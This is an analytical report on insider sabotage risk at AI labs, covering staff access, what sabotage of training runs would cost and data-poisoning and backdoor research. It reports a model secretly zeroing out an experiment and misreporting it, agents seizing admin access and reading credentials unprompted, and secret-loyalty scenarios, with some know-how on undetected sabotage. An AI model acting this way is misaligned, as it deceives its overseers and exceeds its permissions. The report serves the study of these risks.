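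None of this is evidence of sabotage. People who sign a letter reveal their names to their employer, and people who resign lose their access. Both are odd choices for someone planning secret damage. Both also suggest that these people think argument can still work, and the Maven protest gave them some reason to think so. A security team that treated signatures as a warning sign would have to suspect more than 1,300 people, including the head of Anthropic.

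The letters show that serious worry about AI is common among the people who build it. A principled saboteur would presumably share that worry, but would also have to believe that open methods had failed and that secret damage would help. Nobody has measured how many employees hold either belief.

### Poison Fountain

The group behind Poison Fountain, a project that started in January 2026, claims to have taken that further step. It asks website owners to help it feed faulty material, including computer code with deliberate errors, to the programs that collect training data for AI companies. According to Futurism, the group says on its website that it agrees with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and adds, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems."

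The technology news site *The Register* reported, based on a single anonymous source who belonged to the project, that its members work for major American AI companies. Futurism repeats the claim without naming a member or an employer. The website and its stated aim are public, but the identity of the people behind it is unverified. Their anonymity doesn't help settle whether they are insiders, because real insiders would have good reason to stay anonymous and activists would attract more attention by claiming to be insiders.

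Even if the source told the truth, the project does not depend on anyone's job, because anybody with a website can take part. The published accounts do not accuse any member of touching an employer's data or systems. If its members do work at AI companies, the project is better evidence of what they are willing to do than of what insiders can do. The source told *The Register* that nobody could now stop the technology from advancing and that "what's left is weapons". The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" had similar fears but drew the opposite conclusion and asked a government for help.

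The project is unlikely to achieve its aim. Interest in data poisoning grew after an Anthropic study found that a few hundred bad documents could affect even a large model, as Nolan (2025) reports in *A small amount of bad data can 'poison' even the largest AI*. But that experiment planted a narrow backdoor, which made the models produce gibberish when their input contained a particular phrase. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than the leading systems are thought to have. Making a model worse at everything is a different task and probably requires much more poisoned data.

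TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* notes that AI companies also filter the data they collect. If some bad data got through, part of the harm would fall on people who rely on the models, including staff at hospitals and banks.

### Scientists who acted on belief

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed at least two physicists who betrayed it because of their beliefs. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, was a German communist who had fled the Nazis. He joined Britain's bomb research in 1941 and approached Soviet intelligence that same year. In 1944 he moved to the project's laboratory at Los Alamos, and in 1945 he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He confessed in 1950, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

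Theodore Hall arrived at Los Alamos as an 18-year-old Harvard physicist. In October 1944, while on leave in New York, he offered the Soviet Union what he knew about the bomb's design. Hall later said he had feared an American monopoly on nuclear weapons. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him, partly because a trial might have revealed that American codebreakers were reading Soviet messages.

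Both men acted on their own initiative, and neither fits the picture of a failing, resentful employee. Fuchs was a valued member of the theoretical division and made real contributions to the bomb while spying on the project. Historians know of no evidence that either man spoiled a calculation or an experiment.

Their aims help explain this. Hall wanted a second country to have the bomb, and Fuchs wanted to help the Soviet Union, so both needed the research to succeed before they could pass it on. But an AI researcher who thinks nobody should build a superintelligent system would probably speed up the race she wants to stop if she gave the methods to a rival, whereas sabotage would at least slow one of the competitors. Fuchs and Hall are good evidence that trusted scientists will break the law for a cause, but their cases can't show whether a scientist with a different cause would choose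 sabotage.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, more closely resembles today's worried researchers. He joined the project because he feared a German bomb, and left after learning in late 1944 that Germany had given up its attempt. He later spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons.

Most historians doubt that Werner Heisenberg, the most prominent physicist in Germany's wartime nuclear research, deliberately held back a German bomb. They think he had not worked out how to make one. The British secretly recorded him and his colleagues in captivity, and on the night the captives heard about Hiroshima, he greatly overestimated the uranium a bomb would need. Some writers have claimed that he did hold the bomb back, and Thomas Powers made the fullest case in *Heisenberg's War* (1993).

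### Could sabotage be justified?

Suppose an employee has strong evidence that her company's next model could kill a great many people. Her managers have ignored her warnings, and no regulator can act in time. Most people accept damaging property to save lives, such as breaking down a door to reach someone in a fire. Ruining a training run wastes money and computing time, but that loss is trivial compared with a large number of deaths. On this reasoning, it is permissible for her to sabotage the run, and perhaps she ought to.

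Philosophers who write about defending other people usually require that the threat be real and serious, that gentler methods be unavailable, that the harm be proportionate, and that the act have a reasonable chance of working. Some political sabotage arguably met these conditions. The armed wing of the African National Congress (ANC) began bombing government installations in South Africa in 1961, after the state had banned the ANC and suppressed peaceful protest. Nelson Mandela said at his trial that the group had chosen sabotage because it did not involve loss of life, and many people now think he was right.

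That campaign was secret in its methods but open about its purpose, and the group announced itself on the day the campaign began. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), holds that openness helps make civil disobedience acceptable in a nearly just society, because the lawbreaker is appealing to fellow citizens. Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that covert lawbreaking can sometimes be justified too. If Delmas is right, secrecy does not always make sabotage unjustified, but it is harder to say whether an employee at an AI lab could know that her own case met the conditions.

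An employee who sabotages a training run because she believes it is dangerous could easily be wrong about the danger. Experts on AI risk give very different estimates of it, and the evidence inside one company rarely settles the question. Even if she is right, sabotage may not reduce the danger. The company may restart the run within days, and if it is more careful than its competitors, she will have helped a less careful one get ahead.

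Secrecy makes these mistakes harder to correct. A researcher who objects at a meeting may hear a counterargument she hadn't considered. A saboteur can't ask her colleagues to check her reasoning without revealing the plan, and afterwards they can't tell her that she misread the evidence. Executives may also make dangerous decisions in private, without the consent of the people they put at risk. That is a good reason for more outside scrutiny of AI companies, but a weak defense of a secret saboteur, who acts with even less scrutiny than the executives.

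Sabotage may also produce a more dangerous model. Someone who corrupts training data cannot be sure which abilities will suffer, and the damage may weaken the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. If she alters test results, the company will understand its system less well. A company that has lost three weeks may also shorten its safety tests to catch up. This objection applies less to simple destruction, such as deleting a run, than to subtle corruption. But destruction is also easier to discover and repair, so it is less likely to achieve much.

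An employee who sabotages research out of concern about safety would also harm others who share that concern. Safety researchers need access to unreleased models and managers who believe their results. After one proven case of sabotage by a safety researcher, a company would have a reason to restrict the others, and an executive who disliked a worrying test result could suggest that somebody had faked it. Politicians who oppose regulation would also have an easy way to discredit everyone who had signed an open letter. The saboteur therefore risks lasting harm to the cause for a delay of perhaps only days.

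A person who knew that a catastrophe was imminent, and that sabotage would prevent it, could answer all of these objections, so they do not prove that sabotage is always wrong. Employees will almost never have that knowledge, though some may feel as if they do.

### The unilateralist's curse

The risk of error grows when many people can act alone. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When each member of a group can act without the others' agreement, the group's behaviour depends on whichever member is most inclined to act, often the one who has most overestimated the benefits.

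If 1,000 people at a lab have enough access to sabotage a model, and each independently has only a 0.1% chance of wrongly deciding to do so, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). With 100 people it would be about 10%, and with 5,000 it would be over 99%. If each of the original 1,000 were half as likely to act, it would still be about 39%.

The 0.1% is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real figure. The absence of a known case is not very reassuring, because even if every act of sabotage were discovered, finding none among 1,000 people would be statistically compatible with a chance as high as 0.3% per person.

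Employees also do not decide independently, because they read the same arguments and talk to the same colleagues. If the average person's chance of acting stays the same, these shared influences make it less likely that anyone acts at all, but more likely that several people act together. A persuasive essay circulating inside a lab could have this effect.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position give weight to what the others think, even if they feel sure of themselves. An employee considering sabotage can notice that hundreds of colleagues with similar information have apparently decided against it. Some of them may have held back because of fear or self-interest, so their restraint isn't conclusive. But it should lower her confidence, particularly if the colleagues she most respects share her worries and still reject sabotage.

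A defender of sabotage could apply the same argument to the companies. If a dozen labs each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 46%. This is a good argument for rules that bind every lab, but a much weaker one for lone sabotage, because a saboteur can interfere with only one of the twelve.

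## What can people in different jobs at an AI lab reach?

The number of people who could sabotage a model on their own depends on who can reach a lab's code, data and machines. Labs rarely publish this information. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers count the employees and contractors who can use an internal model, those who can train it further, and those who can reach its weights. Developers would send these counts to regulators in confidence, because a detailed description of a lab's defences could help a malicious insider. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that some of their proposals, particularly on insider threats, go beyond current industry practice.

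A spy only needs read access, while a saboteur usually has to change something. Labs tend to give many people read access, since researchers work faster when they can see what their colleagues have tried. Fewer people can change shared systems.

### Access by job

The table shows typical permissions at a large lab, but they vary between companies and even between people with the same job title.

| Job | Can usually read | Can usually change | Who would normally notice a harmful change |
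|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Shared code, experiment results, internal papers, and the weights of models they work on | Experiment code and settings, small training runs, and sometimes the plan for a large one | Colleagues who review the code or repeat the experiment |
| Infrastructure engineers | Training software, system logs, and details of the chips and networks | Software that assigns jobs to chips and saves checkpoints | Engineers on call, and teams whose runs slow down or fail |
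| Data teams | Training data and the rules for filtering it | What goes into the training data, and in what proportions | Researchers who see odd behaviour in the trained model, perhaps weeks later |
| Outside annotators | The questions and answers in their assigned work, sometimes from unreleased models | Their own ratings and example answers | The vendor's quality checkers and the lab's data team |
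| Evaluators | Unreleased models, test questions and scores | Tests, scoring rules and written results | Other evaluators, and managers whom a result surprises |
| Security staff | Records of colleagues' activity, and lists of who has access to what | Permissions, alerts and monitoring rules | Other security staff or an outside auditor |
| Managers and executives | Results and plans from many teams | Priorities, staffing, computing budgets, release decisions and exceptions to rules | Subordinates and the board |
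| Interns | Much of what their team can read | Their team's experiment code | Their supervisor |
| Cleaners and other building staff | Papers, screens and whiteboards in the rooms they enter | Objects and equipment in those rooms | Guards, cameras and routine searches |

A lab can't protect its weights from its own researchers by keeping the weights offline. According to OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, researchers can train new models only if the weights are on the machines they use, and attackers can target those machines and the credentials for accessing them.

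Employees may also hold permissions they don't need. Companies often grant access through roles, which are bundles of permissions, so someone who asks for one dataset may receive a role that gives access to many others. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes this problem and a tool that suggests narrower roles. People check the tool's suggestions.

Every team's experiments run on software that infrastructure engineers maintain. OpenAI said in the same post that it restricts access to the automated systems that build and test this software. Changes to OpenAI's infrastructure need approval from several people, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. Both accounts describe the company's rules in 2024, but not how consistently staff followed them.

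Post-training data deserves particular attention because outsiders usually can't reach it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that most of it comes from private sources, and they think companies probably check it less carefully than web text, where they expect attacks. Some of the people who produce it are not employees. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic as saying that it trained two of its Claude 4 models partly on data from labelling services and paid contractors.

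Evaluators may not be able to change a model, but they control much of what managers learn about it. They may also need access to "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters, because they can't measure a model's dangerous knowledge when it refuses to answer.

Seniority does not reliably predict access. The intern in ByteDance's allegations could reach code that his team's training jobs depended on. Alfozan, a highly paid engineer, did not have permission to enter the room he allegedly bugged, though a cleaner would normally be allowed into a room like it.

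### OpenAI's shared code

The fullest public account of one lab's access practices is a Reuters article on OpenAI that NDTV republished in November 2026. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, or "monorepo". Anyone with access to it could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a service for sharing code, and Slack, a messaging service.

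Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including sandboxes, the closed-off environments where researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified the tools for their own work, and the company did not always test the changes for security problems.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the monorepo does not contain all of its code, critical details of its models or the model weights. It also said it has restricted access to sensitive work and now reviews its internal tools regularly. According to one of Reuters' sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August.

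The two accounts are mostly compatible, because OpenAI's reply is about what the monorepo leaves out, while the complaint is about who could read the rest. Storing weights separately protects them well against theft, but it does less to prevent sabotage, because a saboteur can alter code, data or tests instead.

For the same reason, the unreviewed changes to internal tools are more worrying than the widely readable code. Reuters' sources feared that the modified tools would be vulnerable to outsiders. If their account is right, employees could also alter the tools for testing models without a security specialist reviewing the change. The sources do not say whether employees altered shared tools or only their own copies. Changes to their own copies would affect far fewer people.

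Two break-ins give some idea of what an ordinary employee could see. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that an intruder copied details about OpenAI's technology from staff discussions in 2023 but did not get into the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI said the intruder reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. If so, an employee in sales or recruitment could have read the same discussions. In July 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached some internal systems, including the monorepo.

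### Anthropic and other developers

Anthropic also shares sensitive material widely among its technical staff. In February 2026, it published a report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might commit sabotage, after removing passages that could help people misuse the model or reveal commercial secrets. It gave the full text to its technical employees generally and planned to show it to some outside reviewers, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) confirms that METR received the unredacted version. This sharing has a safety benefit, because Anthropic asked readers of the full text whether the redactions were appropriate.

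Many people with access to Anthropic's models do not work for the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises the company's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers roughly 50,000 people who used its models through platforms for collecting human feedback. Outside vendors had vetted them, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the models as well as rate answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use turned off the filters against biological weapons and the logging of flagged conversations. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse.

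The contractors produced about 133 million exchanges, on average some 2,700 each, or 0.002% of the total. One dishonest annotator would therefore have had little influence over the whole collection, even if all of it had gone into training. The same person could have much more influence over a small, specialised dataset written by only a few experts.

Contractors can also go beyond their assigned access. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic discovered that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model directly. They reached models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The flaw exposed that model for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the route the day it learned of the problem, and says nobody took model weights or breached its core networks.

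Comparable accounts of everyday access at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are hard to find. The court case against Ding, a Google engineer, shows that he could read confidential material about hardware, software and models. In February 2025, an xAI employee could change Grok's instructions without anyone else's confirmation.

Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, interviewed insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers for a State Department study. Its founders told The Washington Times (2024) that staff worked on their laptops in cafés and that some people ran experiments on laptops without proper supervision. They would not name the labs, to protect their sources, so readers cannot use the findings to compare companies. Google DeepMind responded that it takes security seriously.

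### Executives and junior staff

Banerjee and Aarne compare the access of a company's senior leaders and junior staff. Leaders can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need, and influence the people who review it. Junior researchers and engineers lack that authority, but they work directly with training systems, data and weights, and their actions are less visible within the organisation than an executive's.

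An executive who wanted to alter a training run would usually have to ask someone else to do it, and that person could refuse or report the request. A junior engineer may not need any help, although a colleague who reviews her code might reject the change.

Banerjee and Aarne worry mainly that an executive would give a very powerful model a secret loyalty to himself. This seems more plausible than an executive ruining the company's main product, since he would probably lose money and status if it failed. Executives can also affect research without using any technical system themselves, because they decide which tests to run and how much time to allow.

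*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), a *New York Times* article, gives an example of this power. Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no safeguards. Employees also said that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the daily decisions about security.

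Nobody alleges that the executives meant to damage the research, and meeting a release date is an ordinary business reason. But an executive with a bad motive could give the same instruction and the same reason, so subordinates would find it hard to tell the difference.

According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's February 2026 scaling policy, its plan for managing the risks of its models, recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic had not reached that level itself. Its Risk Report from the same month, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, says that defending against "sophisticated insiders" would require more security than the company had achieved.

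### How AI agents extend one person's reach

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor. Labs now give employees agents that search internal files and write code. One person can therefore do much more with the same job and formal permissions.

*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that answers employees' questions about the company's data. In January 2026, OpenAI's data platform held 70,000 datasets and had more than 3,500 internal users. The agent could also search Slack, Google Docs and Notion, where staff keep notes and plans. By May, the platform had 90,000 datasets and about 4,000 users, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees* describes a finance analyst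 who used to spend hours finding and comparing revenue figures and now gets a chart in minutes.

The agent lets employees query only data they already have permission to see, so it doesn't widen anyone's formal access. But this rule can't correct permissions that are too broad. Without an agent, an employee with access to thousands of files irrelevant to their job would have to know where to look. According to Reuters, the size and complexity of OpenAI's monorepo may similarly have deterred some attackers in the past, but agents can now search it. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers.

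Agents can also summarise what they find. Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether a draft of the August Risk Report misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew. The Next Web reports that the model took 24 minutes. It criticised the company for fully redacting an important incident, and revealed that senior staff had disagreed about the risk rating. Anthropic had authorised this review, but an insider with similar access could use an agent to learn about other teams' work and its weak points just as quickly.

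An agent working under an employee's authority can also make changes. Claude now writes a large majority of the code Anthropic adds to its production systems. With this help, an employee can edit software she barely understands, so a lack of skill is less of an obstacle to sabotage than it was. Colleagues may also have more code to review than they can read carefully. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report how much model-written code they adopt without human review, because a model might misbehave on its own. These reports would be just as useful for judging the risk from people.

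Employees often have access to better models than the public does. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Some insiders may also use helpful-only versions. Delaney and colleagues propose measuring how much internal models would help an insider with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. They list sabotage of AI research among the main harms but do not propose a similar test for sabotage.

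Agents can also hinder a saboteur, because a model may refuse a plainly harmful instruction and the company can log everything an employee asks it to do. But a log is useful only if the company keeps it and somebody reads it, and Anthropic failed to record some of its contractors' conversations for eleven months. Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report also disclosed a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources.

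An employee's permissions limit an AI agent only if the agent obeys them. In the incident that led to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the company's own research infrastructure and read hundreds of stored credentials, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Nobody had told the agents to break in. OpenAI then paused research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, and examined the jobs one by one. An insider who directed a similarly capable agent might reach systems that her own job doesn't give her access to.

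## What could an insider do to an experiment or a training run?

An insider could stop a training run, destroy saved work, slow the run down, make the model worse, or give it a hidden behaviour. Engineers would notice a stopped run within minutes and could usually repair the damage cheaply. They might need weeks to notice that a model was slightly worse than it should be, and a hidden behaviour may not appear until somebody supplies the right cue. Researchers have planted hidden behaviours in models and measured the results, so there is good experimental evidence about that kind of harm. There is much less evidence about the others, because labs don't publish tests in which staff try to wreck a run.

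The cost in computing is the easiest to estimate. Suppose a lab trains a model on 10,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour. The run costs $20,000 an hour, $480,000 a day and $28.8 million over 60 days. The largest clusters contain well over 100,000 chips, so a leading lab could lose ten times as much.

### Stopping a run and destroying saved work

The chips in a large run work in step and constantly exchange results, so a failure in one part of the system can halt all of them. An insider who causes such a failure delays the run but does not change the model. Engineers restart from the last checkpoint, and the lab loses the work done since then, plus the time the restart takes. If the software saves a checkpoint every three hours and a restart takes five, the lab loses at most eight hours, or $160,000. Alarms alert staff almost immediately, and system records will often show which account gave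 the command or changed the setting.

Repeated interruptions cost more, partly because engineers search their own code for a fault that isn't there. ByteDance is claiming $1.1 million from its former intern, which would pay for a little over two days of computing in this example.

Destroying saved work can cost far more than a stoppage. If an insider deletes recent checkpoints and the run then breaks down, the lab has to restart from an older copy. Losing five days of work this way would cost $2.4 million, and losing every copy late in the run could cost most of the $28.8 million. Specialists' ratings and example answers are even harder to replace than checkpoints, because the lab has to hire the specialists again instead of rerunning a computation.

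Missing files are obvious to anyone who looks, and storage systems commonly record deletions. But people might not look until the run fails, which could be weeks later. By then the insider may have left the company. Most of the saboteurs in the 2005 Carnegie Mellon study had already left their employers when they attacked.

### Slowing a run

An insider could also make the software that the chips depend on less efficient. The lab would still get the model it planned, but later and at a higher cost. In the example, a 3% loss of efficiency wastes $14,400 a day, or $864,000 (equal to 1.8 days of computing) if nobody notices for 60 days. The slowdown would have to continue for about 167 days to cost as much as five days of lost work, so it is a weak way to harm a single run.

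Sabotage could do more damage in software that every team shares. If it caused a 3% loss on all of a lab's 10,000 chips for a year, the lab would lose about 11 days of computing, worth $5.3 million. The loss would be spread across hundreds of experiments, so no single team would lose enough to complain much.

A slowdown shows up faintly in performance records, because each training step takes slightly longer than before. The altered code also stays in the software's version history, normally with the name of the person who changed it. But engineers have to suspect the code before they look there, and they may blame a 3% slowdown on faulty equipment or a routine update.

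No published experiment appears to have measured how much a malicious employee could slow a large run before colleagues noticed.

### Making a model or an experiment worse

An insider could degrade a model by changing what it learns, for example by introducing faults into its data, settings or code. The run would still finish on time, but the model would make more mistakes than it should. Model sabotage, as Banerjee and Aarne use the term, includes making a model less intelligent, less able to carry out tasks on its own, less aware of its situation, or more expensive to run.

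Some researchers think damage to a model's performance is fairly easy to find, because labs measure performance throughout training. Crude tampering with the weights is especially easy to notice. Anyone who inspects the weights can see that many have been set to zero, and adding random noise makes the model's errors jump sharply compared with the last saved checkpoint.

This is convincing for large or sudden damage, but less so for a small loss of performance present from the start, because the lab has no undamaged version of the same model to compare with. The lab trains its largest model once and judges the result against a forecast based on smaller ones. If the model falls slightly short, the researchers may conclude that one of their ideas didn't work as well at full size.

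The cost depends mainly on how long the fault goes unnoticed. Suppose an insider corrupts the training data on day 10 of the run and engineers discover it on day 30. They have to go back to the checkpoint from day 10 and lose 20 days of computing worth $9.6 million. They also have to find every other model and experiment that used the same data.

Small experiments cost little, but they can affect much larger decisions. A two-day test on 100 chips costs $9,600. If an insider spoils the test and the lab therefore rejects a method that would have saved 5% of the computing in the 60-day run, the lab loses $1.44 million, 150 times the price of the test. The lab may never find out, since researchers seldom return to an idea that seems to have failed.

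A spoiled experiment can look like a successful one. In tests that Anthropic describes on its Alignment Science blog, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent and objected to an experiment it was supposed to run. It replaced an essential part of the experiment with zeros, let the run appear to succeed, and admitted this only when asked directly. The tests were staged and involved an AI model, so they don't show how often people do this. But a person with the same access could do the same, and colleagues who saw only that the run had finished would have no reason to doubt it.

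The damage may also spread from one model to the next, because labs increasingly use existing models to write training data, build practice tasks and grade answers for new ones. Delaney and colleagues warn that someone who corrupts these materials could affect later generations of models, and that the effects could compound. This is plausible, although each new model also gives the lab another chance to notice the problem.

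### Delay and money

Five lost days in the example cost about as much as the share grant that OpenAI gave Alfozan when he joined. A leading lab can afford that, but it may find the time harder to replace, because the chips it would need to catch up are usually in use for other experiments. If the lab gives the damaged run more chips, another team has to wait.

The delay also holds up other teams. The post-training team can't finish its work without the pre-trained model, and the evaluators can't test the model until it exists. An investigation may then take longer than the repair. Once engineers know that one fault was deliberate, they have to check for others, and managers may not want to continue the run until that check is finished. If the chips stand idle for a week, the lab loses $3.4 million, more than the original five days cost.

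A three-week delay could decide which of two closely matched companies gets the customers, the investment or the government contract. The delay matters less if the lab would have had to wait anyway, for instance for a new data centre to open.

Someone who wants to slow AI development, whether for a foreign state or out of conviction, would gain very little from a single week's delay. They would have to interfere repeatedly or corrupt something that takes months to rebuild.

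### Sabotage and subversion

An insider might want to make a model serve someone else rather than make it fail, which Banerjee and Aarne call subversion. The attacker would normally want a subverted model to be excellent at its job, because people are unlikely to adopt a bad one.

One of the milder forms of subversion is systematic ideological bias, such as a consistent slant in favour of the Chinese Communist Party. Evaluators can find it by asking the model many political questions, because the bias is always present. Removing it is harder, since engineers can't easily trace it to particular examples among trillions of fragments of training text. People also disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

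A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until the cue appears. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a coding assistant that adds security flaws only when it detects that it is working on US government software. They think basic backdoors are already feasible.

A sophisticated secret loyalty is at the far end of their range. A model with one would act on it without needing a particular cue and would adapt its behaviour to avoid discovery. They say it differs from a backdoor mainly in the model's own abilities, not in the method of attack. Poisoned data that might give a weak model a simple bias could lead a much stronger one to form a plan.

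Subversion wastes no computing at first, so it costs the lab nothing until the lab discovers the problem and has to decide whether to repair the model or retrain it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, describes complete removal of a backdoor as an unsolved problem. It says that existing methods can reduce the threat but can't assure the owner that the model is clean. A cautious lab might therefore pay for the whole run again. It would also have to check the model's earlier work, including any code the model had written for its successor.

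### What the poisoning experiments found

Most of the experimental evidence concerns data poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that renewed interest in the subject. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model received training text in proportion to its size. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a cue phrase to gibberish.

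The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The researchers treated a rise of 50 in the perplexity of the text after the phrase, a standard measure of unpredictability, as a sign that the attack had worked. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but poisoning it took no more malicious data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where an existing model is trained further on a smaller set of examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the backdoor.

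The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without post-training, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the study does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. The claim that the number of documents needed stays constant is also an extrapolation for models as large as the leading ones.

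In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) held the percentage of poisoned data fixed while varying model size. They fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, up to 2% of which were harmful. Larger models generally learned more of the bad behaviour. The trend was statistically significant for harmful answers and political bias, but not for a backdoor that made the model write insecure code in a particular year. In one family of models, Google's Gemma 2, larger versions were less affected. Size is therefore not a dependable protection against poisoning, although something about how a developer builds a model may protect it.

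The newest experiment addresses two of the questions that Souly and colleagues left open. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during pre-training and checked whether it survived clean post-training. They also chose a more dangerous behaviour, in which the finished model, an agent that types commands into a computer, would download and run an attacker's program on cue. They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (fragments of text), 0.1% of which were poisoned.

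The backdoor survived, and when the cue occurred naturally in the user's request, the largest model issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests. The middle model did so for 51.9% and the smallest for 13.1%. When the cue was a rare string of characters, the figure for the largest model was only 10.5%. Standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. After pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

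The 92.7% success rate counts a request as a success if any of 32 attempts works. That measure suits an attacker who can keep trying, but the rate for a single attempt is lower. The result also came from a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or roughly half a million documents, which is 2,000 times the number in the gibberish experiment. When Hu and colleagues did a single training run with only 2,500 documents and the rare cue, the backdoor worked for 1.4% of requests. A small amount of poison can therefore produce a complex behaviour occasionally, but nobody has shown that it can do so reliably.

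In another experiment, by contrast, a larger model retained less of the poison's effect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studied poison that outsiders could post on public discussion pages to make models favour one name over another. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, 0.1% poison raised the share of answers favouring the chosen name from 55.3% to 73.9%. Training this model to follow instructions removed more than half of the effect. At 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% of the effect remained after such training.

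The two studies' results may conflict because one planted a general preference and the other a backdoor. A general preference affects many ordinary answers, so later training has many chances to correct it, while a backdoor appears only with its cue, which clean post-training data is unlikely to contain. If this explanation is right, post-training gives a lab some protection against planted preferences and much less against backdoors. Both studies used models far smaller than the leading ones.

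### How real are secret loyalties?

Researchers have built simple versions of a secret loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models with up to 32 billion parameters to favour one politician in narrow circumstances. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the test conversations designed to elicit it. A backdoor with a fixed cue was far easier to install, and an AI monitor that read the training data could pick out poisoned examples. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, some of which were secret loyalties to a country. The models did not reveal these behaviours when asked.

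These models show that someone who controls a model's training can make it favour a person or country and conceal the fact, but they do not show a model making plans for its sponsor over weeks or months. The experimenters also controlled the training, which put them in a stronger position than most employees.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that one widely used model consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is the nearest thing to a loyalty in a released product. It doesn't by itself show that anyone planted the behaviour, since a model could pick it up by accident.

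The most alarming scenario remains conjecture. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a scenario in which AI systems loyal to a sponsor take over AI research, tamper with their successors' training to pass on the loyalty, and finally seize power for the sponsor. An insider would need to act only once, but the loyalty would have to survive each new round of training, and no published experiment has tracked such a loyalty through several generations of models.

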